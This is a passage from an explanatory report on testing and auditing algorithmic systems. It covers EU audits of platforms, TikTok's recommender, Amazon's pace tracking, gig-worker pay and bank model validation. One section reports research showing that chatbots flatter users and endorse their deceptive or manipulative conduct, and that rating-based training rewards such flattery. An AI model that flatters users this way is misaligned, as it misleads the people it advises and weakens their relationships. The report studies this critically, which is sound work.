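Outsiders can also hand out a reward themselves. *Good Question!* (2026) studies an experiment that gave upvotes to randomly chosen questions on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another, to see how positive feedback affects contributions. An upvote encourages the person who asked, but it can also make the question more visible and attract more answers, so if that person then contributes more, the cause could be the approval or the extra attention. A site that wanted more contributions would need to know which in order to decide whether to change its voting system or its ranking.

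### Simulated users and creators

Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so some researchers replace them with language models. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) created 13,835 simulated users, each with an age, a gender and a level of education. In each of 20 rounds, a user received a feed of 40 real tweets and chose which to like, repost or comment on, and whom to follow. The researchers varied the news in the feed.

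Simulated users in the control group engaged with news 0.027 times per round. Adding two news posts at random positions raised the rate to 0.227, and adding four raised it to 0.363. Putting two at or near the top of the feed raised engagement to 1.618 times per round, about 60 times the control figure.

Adding news had an effect in the same direction as in an earlier experiment with people, and of similar size after adjusting for how much news each study added. The researchers made no such comparison for the much larger effect of moving news to the top. There is good reason to doubt that figure, because the model read the whole feed at once and chose all its actions together, whereas people scroll through a feed and leave when they get bored. Simulations like this can help researchers decide which rankings to test on people, as Li and colleagues recommend.

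Unlike browser extensions, simulations can also include creators. In *CHASE* (2026), one language model ranks documents, another repeatedly rewrites them to improve their rank, and a third judges their quality. Over 20 rounds, in six subject areas, the features that the ranking rewarded became a less reliable guide to quality even though the ranking never changed, an example of Goodhart's law. The paper makes no claims about real search systems or longer periods. However, creators who ask a language model to rewrite their work for a ranking are doing much the same thing, so the simulation may be more realistic for them than for people who write unaided.

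### Flattering chatbots

Chatbots are easier to test from outside than feeds, because anyone can put the same question to several models and compare the answers. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) examined how 11 leading models respond when people ask for advice. The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did, including when users described manipulating or deceiving someone.

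The researchers then ran two experiments with a total of 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who received flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated these answers as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

These preferences give developers a reason to build flattering models. A company that trains a model on users' ratings, as OpenAI did with its withdrawn GPT-4o update, or judges it by how often people return, will reward flattery even if nobody at the company wants it. The experiments measured what people said they were willing to do, and did not check whether they later made up with anyone. They also show only that this incentive exists. To learn how far developers respond to it, an outsider would need to know what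 they train their models on and why they approve one version over another.

### What outsiders cannot see

Platforms have made outside tests harder. Chan and colleagues describe how X and Reddit restricted researchers' automated access to data. The Reddit audit took its comments from Pushshift, a public archive that has since shut down. Platforms may require a phone number for each account, which makes large sock-puppet audits expensive, and they can block accounts that seem automated.

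Many platforms forbid automated data collection in their terms of service. Morosini and colleagues consulted a law clinic before their test and relied on a 2018 American court decision in favour of researchers who break such terms. Harpenau and colleagues still consider the legal position uncertain. Platforms can also change their algorithms during a study without telling anyone.

Better access would make these tests cheaper and more precise, but some questions need the company's own logs. For example, an outsider can count a political party's negative posts after a ranking change, but cannot tell how many people saw each one.

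Outsiders cannot easily run their own creator-side experiments. A browser extension changes the feed of the person who installs it, but a creator's reward depends on what other people see. To give one creator 20% more reach, researchers would need extensions in the browsers of a large part of that creator's audience, and most of those people use phones, where such extensions generally don't work.

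Working with the company solves this problem but sacrifices some independence. In the 2020 election studies, the lead academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, Meta could not block publication, and the academics took no payment from the company. These protections were strong, but outsiders still could not make Meta take part, and they could not repeat the work without it. EU law now gives some researchers a right to request data from the largest platforms.

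## Platform audits and investigations under the EU Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 EU law, gives researchers the right to request platform data. Its strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess the harm their systems may do and pay an outside firm to check their compliance every year. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can investigate and fine them. A single recommender system can therefore go through self-assessment, an external audit, independent tests and a regulator's investigation, as TikTok's has.

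### From risk assessment to fine

1. **Risk assessment (Article 34).** At least once a year, the platform assesses the "systemic risks" of its service, such as harm to public health, minors or elections, and considers how the design of its recommender affects them. It must also do this before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks.
2. **Mitigation (Article 35).** The platform takes measures against these risks, which must be reasonable, proportionate and effective.
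3. **Audit (Article 37).** The platform hires an independent auditor each year and gives it the relevant data. The auditor's opinion on each duty is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless it is fully positive, the auditor recommends changes and the platform has to respond in a published report.
4. **Data access (Article 40).** Regulators can demand the data they need to check compliance, and qualifying researchers can request data to study the risks.
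5. **Investigation and penalties.** The Commission can open formal proceedings and issue preliminary findings. As IT-Online explains, the platform may then read the investigation file and reply in writing, while the Commission consults a board of national regulators. A final decision can bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission can also close a case by making a company's promises legally binding.

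Article 34 requires more of a company than the AI Act's internal-control procedure does, because the company has to consider how its design affects people. If the DSA had applied in 2018, Facebook would probably have had to assess its new ranking's effects on elections before launch, but it might still have missed how political parties would respond. The DSA requires platforms to consider deliberate manipulation, such as the use of fake accounts, but a party that writes harsher posts to get more comments is using the platform much as its designers intended.

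The audits reach the public slowly. According to Google, the accounting firm EY finished the company's second set of audits on 27 August 2025. They covered June 2024 to May 2025, and the public could read them only in late November, almost 18 months after the start of that period. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within weeks, which is a concern with delays this long.

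### What the auditors check

The first DSA audits, published in late 2024, followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for examining information other than past financial accounts. Its techniques nevertheless come from financial auditing. An auditor could apply them to a "not interested" button, which lets users ask for less of a certain kind of video, as follows:

| Technique | What the auditor might do |
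|---|---|
| Inspection | Read the policy, the design documents and a sample of the code |
| Inquiry | Ask the product manager what the button does |
| Observation | Watch an engineer demonstrate it |
| Confirmation | Get supporting evidence directly from a third party, such as a contractor who tested it |
| Re-performance | Press the button and check that the system responds as documented |

These checks suit a company's accounts, because an approval step that works today will usually work tomorrow unless someone changes it. A recommender, however, keeps learning from what people watch. Suppose diet videos make up 30% of a user's feed. She presses the button, and their share falls to 5% the next day. But she lingers on the few that still appear, and three weeks later their share is back to 25%. An auditor who tested the button only on the first day would correctly report that it worked, but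 would miss the later increase.

The auditor would have to follow accounts for weeks to discover the relapse. Testing whether a better button reduces the time people spend on the app at night is even harder, because it requires a control group.

The Act's auditing rules allow such work. Holznagel (2025) points out in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that auditors must analyse algorithmic systems, and must test them if they have "reasonable doubts" about compliance. Holznagel argues that research, press coverage and whistleblowers had given auditors plenty of reason for such doubts about recommender systems. Yet EY stated in its YouTube report that it gave no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of the platform's algorithms. KPMG made a similar statement about TikTok, and Deloitte about LinkedIn. EY did inspect YouTube's documentation and code to check that the main ranking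 factors matched those YouTube describes to the public.

The auditors also avoided saying what the law requires. EY's contract with Meta ruled out opinions on legal interpretation, so EY assessed Facebook against the wording of the Act and, where available, "management's definition" of vague terms. Facebook, for example, defined the "timely" handling of a complaint as 72 hours. Publishing such definitions is useful, but an auditor who accepts them is checking whether the platform meets its own standard.

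The law is partly to blame. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, notes that the duties to assess and mitigate risks are new and have no settled benchmarks, so auditors had to either make subjective judgements or avoid them. Most auditors avoided them. At least three first-round auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when a new feature needs a risk assessment before launch, but none of the three said that a particular feature should have had one.

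### Four platforms compared

*Beyond the Checkbox*, presented at the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, compares the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which total about 180 pages. It covers how the auditors examined three duties that depend on algorithms.

| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the recommender works | Compared recommendations before and after a change of settings | Checked that the settings were available and easy to reach | Could not confirm that the settings worked properly throughout the period |
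| Show minors no adverts based on profiling | Reported "reasonable accuracy" in telling minors from adults, but gave no figures | Accepted the age that users state | Gave no opinion on the broader duty to protect minors |
| Target no adverts using sensitive data, such as health or political opinions | Checked that advertisers could not select such categories | Noted that advertisers were contractually responsible for their data | Tested that the system blocked adverts with forbidden keywords |

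Even the same firm, EY, used different tests for the same duty. For YouTube, it checked whether a setting changed the recommendations, while for Facebook and Instagram it checked that the setting existed. A positive opinion therefore meant different things on different platforms. None of the advertising checks would reveal whether advertisers could reach much the same audience through a related category. For example, an advertiser who cannot select people with diabetes may be able to select people interested in sugar-free recipes.

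KPMG was more open about the limits of its TikTok audit, writing that it could not get enough evidence on all the changes TikTok had made to its recommenders. It therefore could not determine whether users' choices had altered the recommendations appropriately over the whole period. TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted such limits, while other platforms received positive conclusions on evidence that was no more complete. This gives auditors an incentive to leave gaps out of their reports, because admitting them can produce a worse result for the client.

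The researchers could read only the public versions of the reports. Confidential annexes may describe more thorough tests, and the researchers could not check whether the auditors did what they reported.

One proposal is to add sock-puppet audits that run for weeks, partly because a platform's own explanations can be unreliable. It cites earlier research in which TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who relied on such explanations would be working from a mistaken description of TikTok's system.

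In an illustrative test, researchers give some scripted accounts ages from 14 to 17 and others ages from 18 to 25, with the same mix of interests, such as gaming and fitness, in both groups. The accounts use a platform for up to an hour a day for 20 days, and the researchers count the adverts that match each account's interests. They conclude that the platform is profiling minors unless the minors' accounts receive significantly fewer matching adverts than the adults' accounts.

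The law bans all advertising to minors based on profiling, so under that rule a platform that profiled minors half as much as adults could pass the test while breaking the law. A platform that obeyed the law could also fail by chance if the test used too few accounts. Comparing minors with different interests would probably work better. If young gamers see no more gaming adverts than young fitness fans do, the platform is probably not using their interests to target adverts. A difference would still need investigating, because an advert can match the video beside it without any profiling.

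The researchers also acknowledge that each platform needs its own software, that scripted behaviour is crude, and that repeated audits have often failed to reproduce earlier results. They want these tests to complement ordinary audits, which also cover areas such as security and governance. Even a perfect sock-puppet audit would show only what a feed recommends, not how the feed affects people.

### Did later audits improve?

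EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the 19 audits in the first round. Most platforms received positive opinions on risk assessment and mitigation, some with comments. Auditors gave no opinion on these duties for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok because the Commission was already investigating them. The auditors' industry group had recommended withholding opinions in such cases because the Commission might hold important evidence the auditor had not seen.

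Holznagel finds no basis in the Act for skipping duties under investigation. The auditors' reasoning is also weak, because somebody else might always know more and EY itself reported that Meta had cooperated fully. Albert suspects that the auditors feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them. Whatever their motive, auditors give no opinion on the duties that most concern the regulator.

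X was the exception. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, gave negative opinions despite an open investigation. Among other things, FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender contributed to systemic risks. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the investigation and legal uncertainty. For the second round of audits, X hired BDO instead, which gave no opinion on the duties under investigation.

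KPMG (2026) compared the two rounds and found that positive opinions rose from 72% to 79% of the total, while negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. KPMG audits TikTok, so it has an interest in the reputation of these audits, but anyone can check its figures against the published reports. The figures are less encouraging than they look because they appear to weight every duty equally, from minor transparency duties to the duty to assess the recommender. KPMG also says that the Commission's investigations still constrained the auditors' conclusions.

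Most platforms still received negative overall opinions in the second round, 19 in all, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. Only Stripchat received a fully positive opinion, and Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments. A negative conclusion on a single duty seems to be enough for a negative overall opinion, which would explain the apparent conflict with KPMG's percentages.

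The platforms' own risk assessments changed little in substance between the first and second rounds. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration*, which reviews the platforms' reporting on elections and public debate, describes the second round as consolidation rather than learning. It recommends that platforms publish measurable indicators so that outsiders can check whether their mitigation works. The paperwork may well have improved, but there is little sign that platforms or auditors had started to measure effects on people.

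### TikTok Lite

In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite, a new version of its app, in France and Spain. Its rewards programme gave users points for tasks such as watching and liking videos, following creators and inviting friends to join. Lacourt (2024), in *TikTok to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite rewards programme from the EU*, reports that users could exchange the points for Amazon vouchers, PayPal gift cards or TikTok's own coins.

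The programme rewarded behaviour more openly than most systems do. It also gave people a reason to like videos they did not enjoy, which would make likes a less reliable guide to their tastes. The Commission was concerned that the programme could be addictive, particularly for minors, and that TikTok had not submitted the risk assessment required before such a launch.

According to the European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024), the Commission opened formal proceedings over the rewards programme on 22 April and warned that it intended to suspend it. TikTok suspended the programme voluntarily two days later. It then committed to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would get round the withdrawal. The Commission made these commitments binding on 5 August, 105 days after the proceedings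 began. It was the first case the Commission closed under the Act.

The case moved quickly because it is easy to prove that a document is missing. The Commission did not have to show that the points made anyone watch more videos, and it closed the case without deciding whether they did. Requiring an assessment before launch can stop an obviously risky reward before it spreads, but it helps much less when the assessment a company submits addresses the wrong questions.

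### The wider TikTok investigation

The Commission had already opened a broader investigation of TikTok on 19 February 2024. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) lists its main strands:

| Subject | Preliminary findings | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency of advertising | May 2025 | Closed by binding commitments in December 2025 |
| Researchers' access to public data | October 2025 | Preliminary findings |
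| Addictive design | February 2026 | Preliminary findings |
| Protection of minors' accounts | July 2026 | Preliminary findings |
| "Rabbit hole" effect | November 2026 | Preliminary findings |

The July findings concerned privacy settings. According to ChinaTechNews' *EU charges TikTok with failing to protect children’s privacy under the DSA* (2026), users aged 13 to 15 could easily make their accounts public, and anyone online could see the accounts of 16- and 17-year-olds.

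Separate Commission proceedings against TikTok concern Romania's 2024 presidential election, which the country's constitutional court annulled after reports of online manipulation. According to the digital-rights group EFF, the proceedings focus on TikTok's recommender and the risk that coordinated fake accounts could exploit it. They come closer than TikTok's other cases to examining a supply-side response, because they concern people who produce activity to raise a candidate's reach.

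### Addictive design

On 6 February 2026 the European Commission issued preliminary findings on TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) says that constantly "rewarding" users with new content fuels the urge to keep scrolling. The Commission based its view on TikTok's risk assessments, internal data and answers to its questions, along with scientific research and interviews with experts on subjects such as behavioural addiction.

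According to the Commission, TikTok's risk assessment disregarded important signs of compulsive use, including how long minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it. A platform can measure both from its own logs, so TikTok needed no new method to include them.

The Commission also criticised TikTok's remedies, saying that users can easily dismiss the screen-time tools and that parental controls demand time and skill from parents. It said TikTok needed to change its basic design, for instance by disabling infinite scroll over time, adding effective screen-time breaks and adapting the recommender. In *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), a TikTok spokesperson called the findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform" and said the company would challenge them.

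### Rabbit holes

The European Commission's preliminary findings of 6 November 2026 concern TikTok's recommender itself. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes how the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even if the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. The feed uses viewing time as a proxy for interest, so a teenager who finds it hard to look away from videos about weight loss gets more of them.

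Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that the investigators obtained TikTok's internal documents and data and studied some 20,000 videos, with advice from specialists in mental health and system design. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" videos, because the alleged harm comes from repetition. An official said the investigators had not needed the exact algorithm. The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, which also prevents outside researchers from checking them. TikTok can, however, examine and challenge the evidence.

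TikTok had identified much of the problem itself. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) compares the findings with TikTok's 2025 risk assessment, which calls repeated videos on one theme "Concentrated Content."

| Question | TikTok's 2025 assessment | Commission's preliminary view |
|---|---|---|
| Can repeated videos harm people even if each one is allowed? | Yes | Yes |
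| How serious is the risk? | Medium-high before mitigation and medium afterwards, for a broad category of "Online Engagement Risks" | TikTok did not assess it adequately |
| Does TikTok's software for varying the feed work? | It avoids series of similar videos, but the report does not say how much repetition it allows | It does not reduce repetition enough |
| Do users' own controls work? | Evidence on how many people use them, not on their effect | Refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and "not interested" stops working after a while |

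The two sides therefore agree that the risk exists but disagree about whether TikTok measured and reduced it. Isola's analysis supports the Commission on measurement. TikTok based its "medium" rating partly on figures for the removal of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But the software for varying the feed deals with videos that TikTok allows, so removal figures cannot show whether it works.

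TikTok seems to have had a way to get better evidence. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review, which found that TikTok had excluded a control group of about 10% of its users from changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Comparing such a group with other users could show how much the changes reduced repeated exposure. The control group included a 16-year-old American who took his own life in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. His case shows why withholding a safety measure from a control group can be hard to justify, even though withholding most other features is harmless.

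The first audit does not help decide who is right. KPMG gave no opinion on whether TikTok had properly assessed its systemic risks, mitigated them or protected minors, because the Commission was investigating. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, cites two Amnesty International studies, from 2023 and 2025, that documented how the feed could draw children who watched videos about mental health towards depressive and suicidal content. The first appeared about ten months before KPMG signed its report. Amnesty reported more about the feed than KPMG did, although only KPMG had a legal right to TikTok's data.

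The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly say they want, stop using viewing time to recommend content, make its controls easier to use and test the algorithm regularly. Creators would probably respond to the new signals. If tapping "interested" counted for more than watching to the end, some would start asking viewers to tap. The tests would therefore need to cover what creators post as well as what viewers see, but the published findings concern only viewers.

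TikTok rejects the November findings as "fundamentally inaccurate". The company says that the findings misrepresent its platform's architecture and that it gives users "direct and intuitive control" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). This reply does not address the claim that the controls stop working after a while.

None of the open findings is final. In a round-up on 30 November, the European Commission (2026) still described TikTok as "preliminarily" in breach. The Commission issued preliminary findings against X in July 2024 and fined it €120 million for breaching transparency duties nearly 17 months later, in December 2025. At that pace, a decision on TikTok's addictive design would come in mid-2027 and one on rabbit holes in spring 2028. The Commission has also proposed a separate law, the KIDS Act, which would forbid platforms from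 relying solely on engagement when they recommend content to children. Officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired that provision.

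## Workplace systems that set pace, pay and ratings

Workers whose employer uses software to allocate tasks, track pace or set pay can lose their income if they ignore the system, so they have less choice than TikTok users, who can close the app if they dislike the feed. As Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of effort predicts, workers may move time and care away from whatever the system does not measure.

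*The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a US Senate HELP Committee staff report on Amazon's warehouses, describes a system that tracks how many items workers handle per hour, how many seconds each task takes and how long workers go without scanning anything. In jobs such as picking (taking ordered items out of storage), Amazon ranks workers by the number of items they handle and automatically sends disciplinary write-ups to the slowest 5%. Repeated write-ups can lead to dismissal.

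Obeying a safety rule can therefore lower a worker's score. Suppose a picker handles 300 items an hour, or one every 12 seconds. One item in 20 is on a high shelf, and fetching a step stool adds another 12 seconds. A picker who always fetches the stool handles about 286 items an hour, nearly 5% fewer than a colleague who stretches instead.

Workers told the committee's staff that they did skip such steps. One described people as "scared to take time to grab step stools". Others lifted heavy boxes alone, although Amazon's rules require two people, because a colleague who stopped to help could lose time on their own record. People respond to the rules they believe are in force, and these workers' fear may have exceeded the risk. In October 2020, Amazon sent automatic write-ups only to workers who averaged less than half their expected rate, so fetching a stool would rarely have triggered one.

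These interviews show how a score can discourage safe work, but not how often it does. The staff interviewed 135 people, out of a US workforce that Amazon puts at more than 800,000, and workers with complaints were probably more likely to come forward. Amazon says its expectations are reasonable because they reflect what each site's team achieves in a given week. That keeps targets achievable, but if most of a team saves time by not using the stool, the target could rise for everyone.

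Ratings can have a similar effect on drivers. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, by two Human Rights Watch researchers (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026), reports that drivers in a dozen countries accepted rides they considered unsafe because refusing could lower their ratings and endanger their accounts. It also cites a 2020 ruling by a Bologna court against the delivery company Deliveroo. The company's system reduced riders' access to shifts if they had missed work, even through illness or a strike, which gave them a reason to work while ill.

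Output figures would miss all of this. An evaluator needs at least four other measures:

| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Injuries | Compare sites or shifts with different targets, and check the employer's records against medical or insurance records |
| Skipped safety steps | Watch a random sample of tasks at different target speeds |
| Hours | Count waiting and unpaid time as well as time on a task |
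| Refusal of unprofitable or unsafe work | Compare the offers workers accept with those they refuse, and see what happens to their ratings afterwards |

### What Amazon's own studies found

Amazon had done its own studies of the link between work pace and injury. The committee's majority staff, who worked for its chairman, Senator Bernie Sanders, learned of the studies from an employee's testimony in a case over safety citations in Washington State. Amazon then gave the staff eight internal documents, all of which they had already identified. GeekWire notes Amazon's objection that the report came from Sanders, not the committee.

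The largest study, Project Soteria, began in 2020 after injury rates at Amazon fell 40% below their 2019 level in the early months of the pandemic. Its team analysed more than 4 million data points on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks to find out which of 42 variables explained the fall. Two temporary policies seemed to help. Amazon had stopped disciplining people for slow work and had given them more time off. Each extra 15 hours of flexible time was associated with a 15% lower likelihood of a reported injury. At some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first write-up for working too slowly.

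A second study, Project Elderwand, looked at back injuries among pickers in robotic warehouses around 2021. It put the upper limit for a ten-hour shift at 1,940 picks, or about 216 an hour after breaks. Pickers averaged 2,398, and some sites exceeded 3,000.

The teams made several proposals:

| Proposal | What happened |
|---|---|
| Keep the pause in speed-related discipline | Leaders rejected it in 2020 |
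| Test more flexible time off at some sites | Leaders apparently rejected it in 2020 |
| Send write-ups to the slowest 3% instead of 5% | Amazon did this in October 2020 but later returned to 5% |
| Move pickers to another job for at least a quarter of the shift | Amazon ran a pilot in 2021, and the staff found no evidence that it made the scheme permanent |
| Leave 10 to 15 seconds between the containers that robots bring to each worker | Amazon halted the planned pilot in 2022 |
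| Enforce the limit of 1,940 picks with compulsory breaks | Amazon tried the software but did not adopt the limit |

Records show that leaders refused at first because they wanted ideas that would reduce injuries "without negatively impacting rate/productivity" or late deliveries. The Soteria team then estimated that pickers could go from 282 to 341 items an hour without getting hurt more often, but only with full staffing, about seven times as much unpaid time off and far more write-ups, which the same team had linked to injuries.

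The job-rotation pilot suggests that work can be made safer without losing much output. At one warehouse in Washington State, injuries to muscles and joints fell by half among pickers who changed jobs during the shift. Their pace dropped from 300 items an hour to 260 at first, but by the end of the pilot it was higher than at the start. A single site over three months is weak evidence, but surely enough to justify a larger trial.

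### The dispute over the findings

In 2022 Amazon's head of workplace safety asked another internal team, Core AI, to check Soteria's work. Core AI's economists and engineers found no statistically significant causal link between speed and injury. In their data, faster workers had fewer injuries, and people who averaged 250 items an hour had nearly half the injury rate of people who averaged 100. The team suggested that some workers were both slower and more prone to injury, and called this "frailty".

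Core AI acknowledged a serious weakness in this comparison. It could not follow individuals over time, so a picker who slowed down because of a sore shoulder and then reported it would appear as a slow worker who got hurt. It also had data on how fast people worked but not on how fast Amazon expected them to work, so it could not test the concern that people rush to meet demanding targets.

Soteria's results are open to a similar objection, and neither study settles the question. A worker in pain may slow down, receive a write-up and only then report the injury, so the write-up may not have caused it. The pandemic also changed much else in warehouses, and workers with more time off may recover at home without reporting an injury.

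Amazon could have come closer with an experiment that added the 10-second gaps at randomly chosen workstations and compared injuries there with injuries at the others. Instead, it followed Core AI's recommendation to halt the pilot. It then tested more frequent safety meetings for new staff and concluded that these reduced muscle and joint injuries. Core AI's review resembled independent validation because Core AI had not built Soteria's analysis. But Core AI also worked for Amazon, and it recommended looking for measures that would not substantially harm productivity.

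Elderwand estimated that its limit would reduce the risk of injuries to muscles and joints by 19.1%. The limit would also cut picks by 19.1%, from 2,398 to 1,940, so the estimate seems to assume that risk falls in proportion to picks. But the study also found that each additional 100 picks raised injury risk by 0.7% to 0.9%, which means 458 fewer picks would reduce the risk by only about 3% or 4%. The two figures may refer to different kinds of injury, but a manager weighing the cost of the limit would want to know which to use.

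Amazon replied that Soteria was "analytically unsound" and that the company had never used it. The criticism of Soteria's methods has some merit, but it does not explain the 2020 decisions, which came two years before Core AI's review and which the documents attribute to productivity. Amazon also said the Elderwand pilot showed that compulsory breaks were ineffective. However, according to testimony that Amazon's own lawyers cited, the software could not enforce the limit. The pilot was also too small to measure injuries, so it showed that the tool failed but not whether the limit itself was effective.

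More broadly, Amazon argues that its deliveries have become faster while its injury rate has fallen. It reports that recordable injuries, those needing more than first aid, fell by 28% from 2019 to 2023. But it attributes the faster deliveries to keeping goods closer to customers, not to people working faster, so the trend is weak evidence about the effect of pace.

The two sides also compare Amazon with different employers. The Senate HELP Committee staff calculated that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023, while Amazon compares itself with warehouse employers that have more than 1,000 employees. Both comparisons use recorded injuries, which are a proxy for harm. The committee staff allege that Amazon's first-aid clinics keep some injuries off the record by delaying referrals to doctors. Amazon denies this and says a federal investigation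 of its records found only small clerical errors.

Amazon's best evidence comes from outside the company. In the Washington State case, a judge heard six weeks of testimony and the criticisms of Soteria, then cancelled the citations and ruled that the state had not established that the pace of work was hazardous. Amazon reports that it also won on appeal. The ruling did not determine how many injuries a slower pace would prevent.

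### Drivers' own records

Gig workers can sometimes measure a system without the company's help, because the app keeps a record of their trips and they can ask for a copy. Binns, Stein and Datta (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, worked with drivers and union organisers to collect records of 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in the UK. They compared pay and working time before and after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, under which an algorithm varies the fare and the driver's pay from trip to trip.

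After the change, drivers earned less and Uber kept a larger share. Pay and job offers became less predictable, inequality between drivers grew, and drivers spent more time waiting for work. A study that measured only pay per trip would miss the effect of longer waits. A driver who earns £10 for a 20-minute trip makes £20 an hour if the wait between trips is ten minutes, but only £15 if it is 20 minutes.

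The sample covers many trips but few drivers, and drivers who work with a union may differ from the rest. A before-and-after comparison also cannot separate the effect of the new pricing from other changes, such as more drivers competing for the same passengers. The study measures what the system pays and how long people wait, but learning whether drivers became choosier or accepted worse trips would require a record of refused offers.

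A smaller American project, *FairFare* (2025), gathered data on 76,625 rides from 45 drivers between 2017 and 2024. Passengers paid an average of $24.71 per ride, of which drivers received $13.60 (55%) before tips. Some of the rest covers fees, so the platform does not keep all of it. Uber does not appear to publish when it changes its pricing in each area, which makes it hard for outsiders to choose the dates for a comparison like the British one.

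### The EU Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, would make such studies easier. It gives people who work through apps the right to take their data, including ratings, with them and to have the platform send it directly to a third party. Platforms must also disclose the main factors in their automated decisions and how much weight each one carries.

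The directive requires platforms to evaluate, at least every two years, how individual decisions that their systems take or support affect workers, including their working conditions and equal treatment. Platforms must involve workers' representatives in the evaluation and send them information on the results, which authorities can also request. Separately, platforms must assess the risks their systems pose to health and safety, such as accidents, physical strain and stress. They may not use these systems in a way that "puts undue pressure on platform workers" or endangers their health.

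The platform carries out both assessments itself, so this is self-certification, though with workers involved. The directive offers some protection against results that merely suit the platform. Platforms may not dismiss or punish staff for carrying out the two-yearly evaluation, and those staff must have the authority to override automated decisions. Workers' representatives can also choose an expert to help them when a platform plans to introduce a system or change it substantially. If the platform has more than 250 workers in the country, it pays the expert's reasonable costs. However, the expert has no express right to test the system.

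The two-yearly evaluation could easily miss an incentive effect because it covers decisions about individual people. A driver who accepts a dangerous ride to protect a rating may never receive a penalty, so there is no bad decision to evaluate. The safety assessment is more likely to detect the effect because it covers the risks of the whole system. But it applies only to people who have, or should have, employee status, so a genuinely self-employed courier is covered by the two-yearly evaluation but not by the safety assessment or the ban on undue pressure.

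Few workers have these rights yet. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so on time, while Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden had done so in part. Simet and Bacciarelli, writing the day before the deadline, counted three countries, leaving out Lithuania, and found that eight, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, reports that unions fear some governments will weaken existing protections when they write the directive into law. Even in the four countries that met the deadline, a platform could wait until late 2028 to complete its first two-yearly evaluation.

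Regulators can already act on automated decisions without the directive. In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for using automated systems to dismiss drivers. Such a case can show that a company broke the law, but it does not measure how the threat of suspension changed the behaviour of drivers who kept their accounts.

### Scores for using AI

The directive covers platforms that organise work on request, such as ride-hailing and delivery apps, so it would probably not apply to an ordinary warehouse or office. Yet EPRS (2025), a study for the European Parliament, found that algorithmic management is spreading well beyond platforms and often makes work more intense, even where a human manager makes the final decision. It also found that digital tools can end up managing people even when nobody designed them to.

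An AI assistant becomes a workplace rating tool if an employer ranks staff by how much they use it. Suppose a company counts the prompts each employee sends, hoping that people will learn to work faster. One employee uses five prompts to produce a weekly report that used to take three hours. Another asks for 40 versions of an email when one would have been enough. The second employee ranks higher, and a manager who looks only at the usage log will conclude that the policy is working.

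The company could test this by introducing the ranking in randomly chosen teams first and comparing their finished work, errors and hours with those of the other teams. It should also count the time colleagues spend correcting what the assistant produced, because this work falls on people whose own usage may look low. An outsider would find this harder to study than Uber's pricing, because a driver's trip record shows both the work and the pay, while a log of prompts does not show whether the work was good.

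## How banks' models are validated and what happened when banks used their own

When Amazon asked one internal team to check another's study of injuries, it could decide how independent the checkers should be. US banks, by contrast, have had official guidance on validating their models since at least 2000, and regulators issued a fuller version in 2011 that covered who should do the checking. Validation matters because a bank that misjudges how many borrowers will default can fail and lose other people's money. Banking also offers unusually good evidence on self-certification, since international rules let many large banks estimate the risks that determined how much capital they had to hold.

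### What the 2011 guidance asked for

The OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) is the text that the Federal Reserve issued as SR 11-7. The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks. The guidance told banks to validate a model before using it, as far as the data allowed, and to review it at least once a year afterwards. Validation had three parts:

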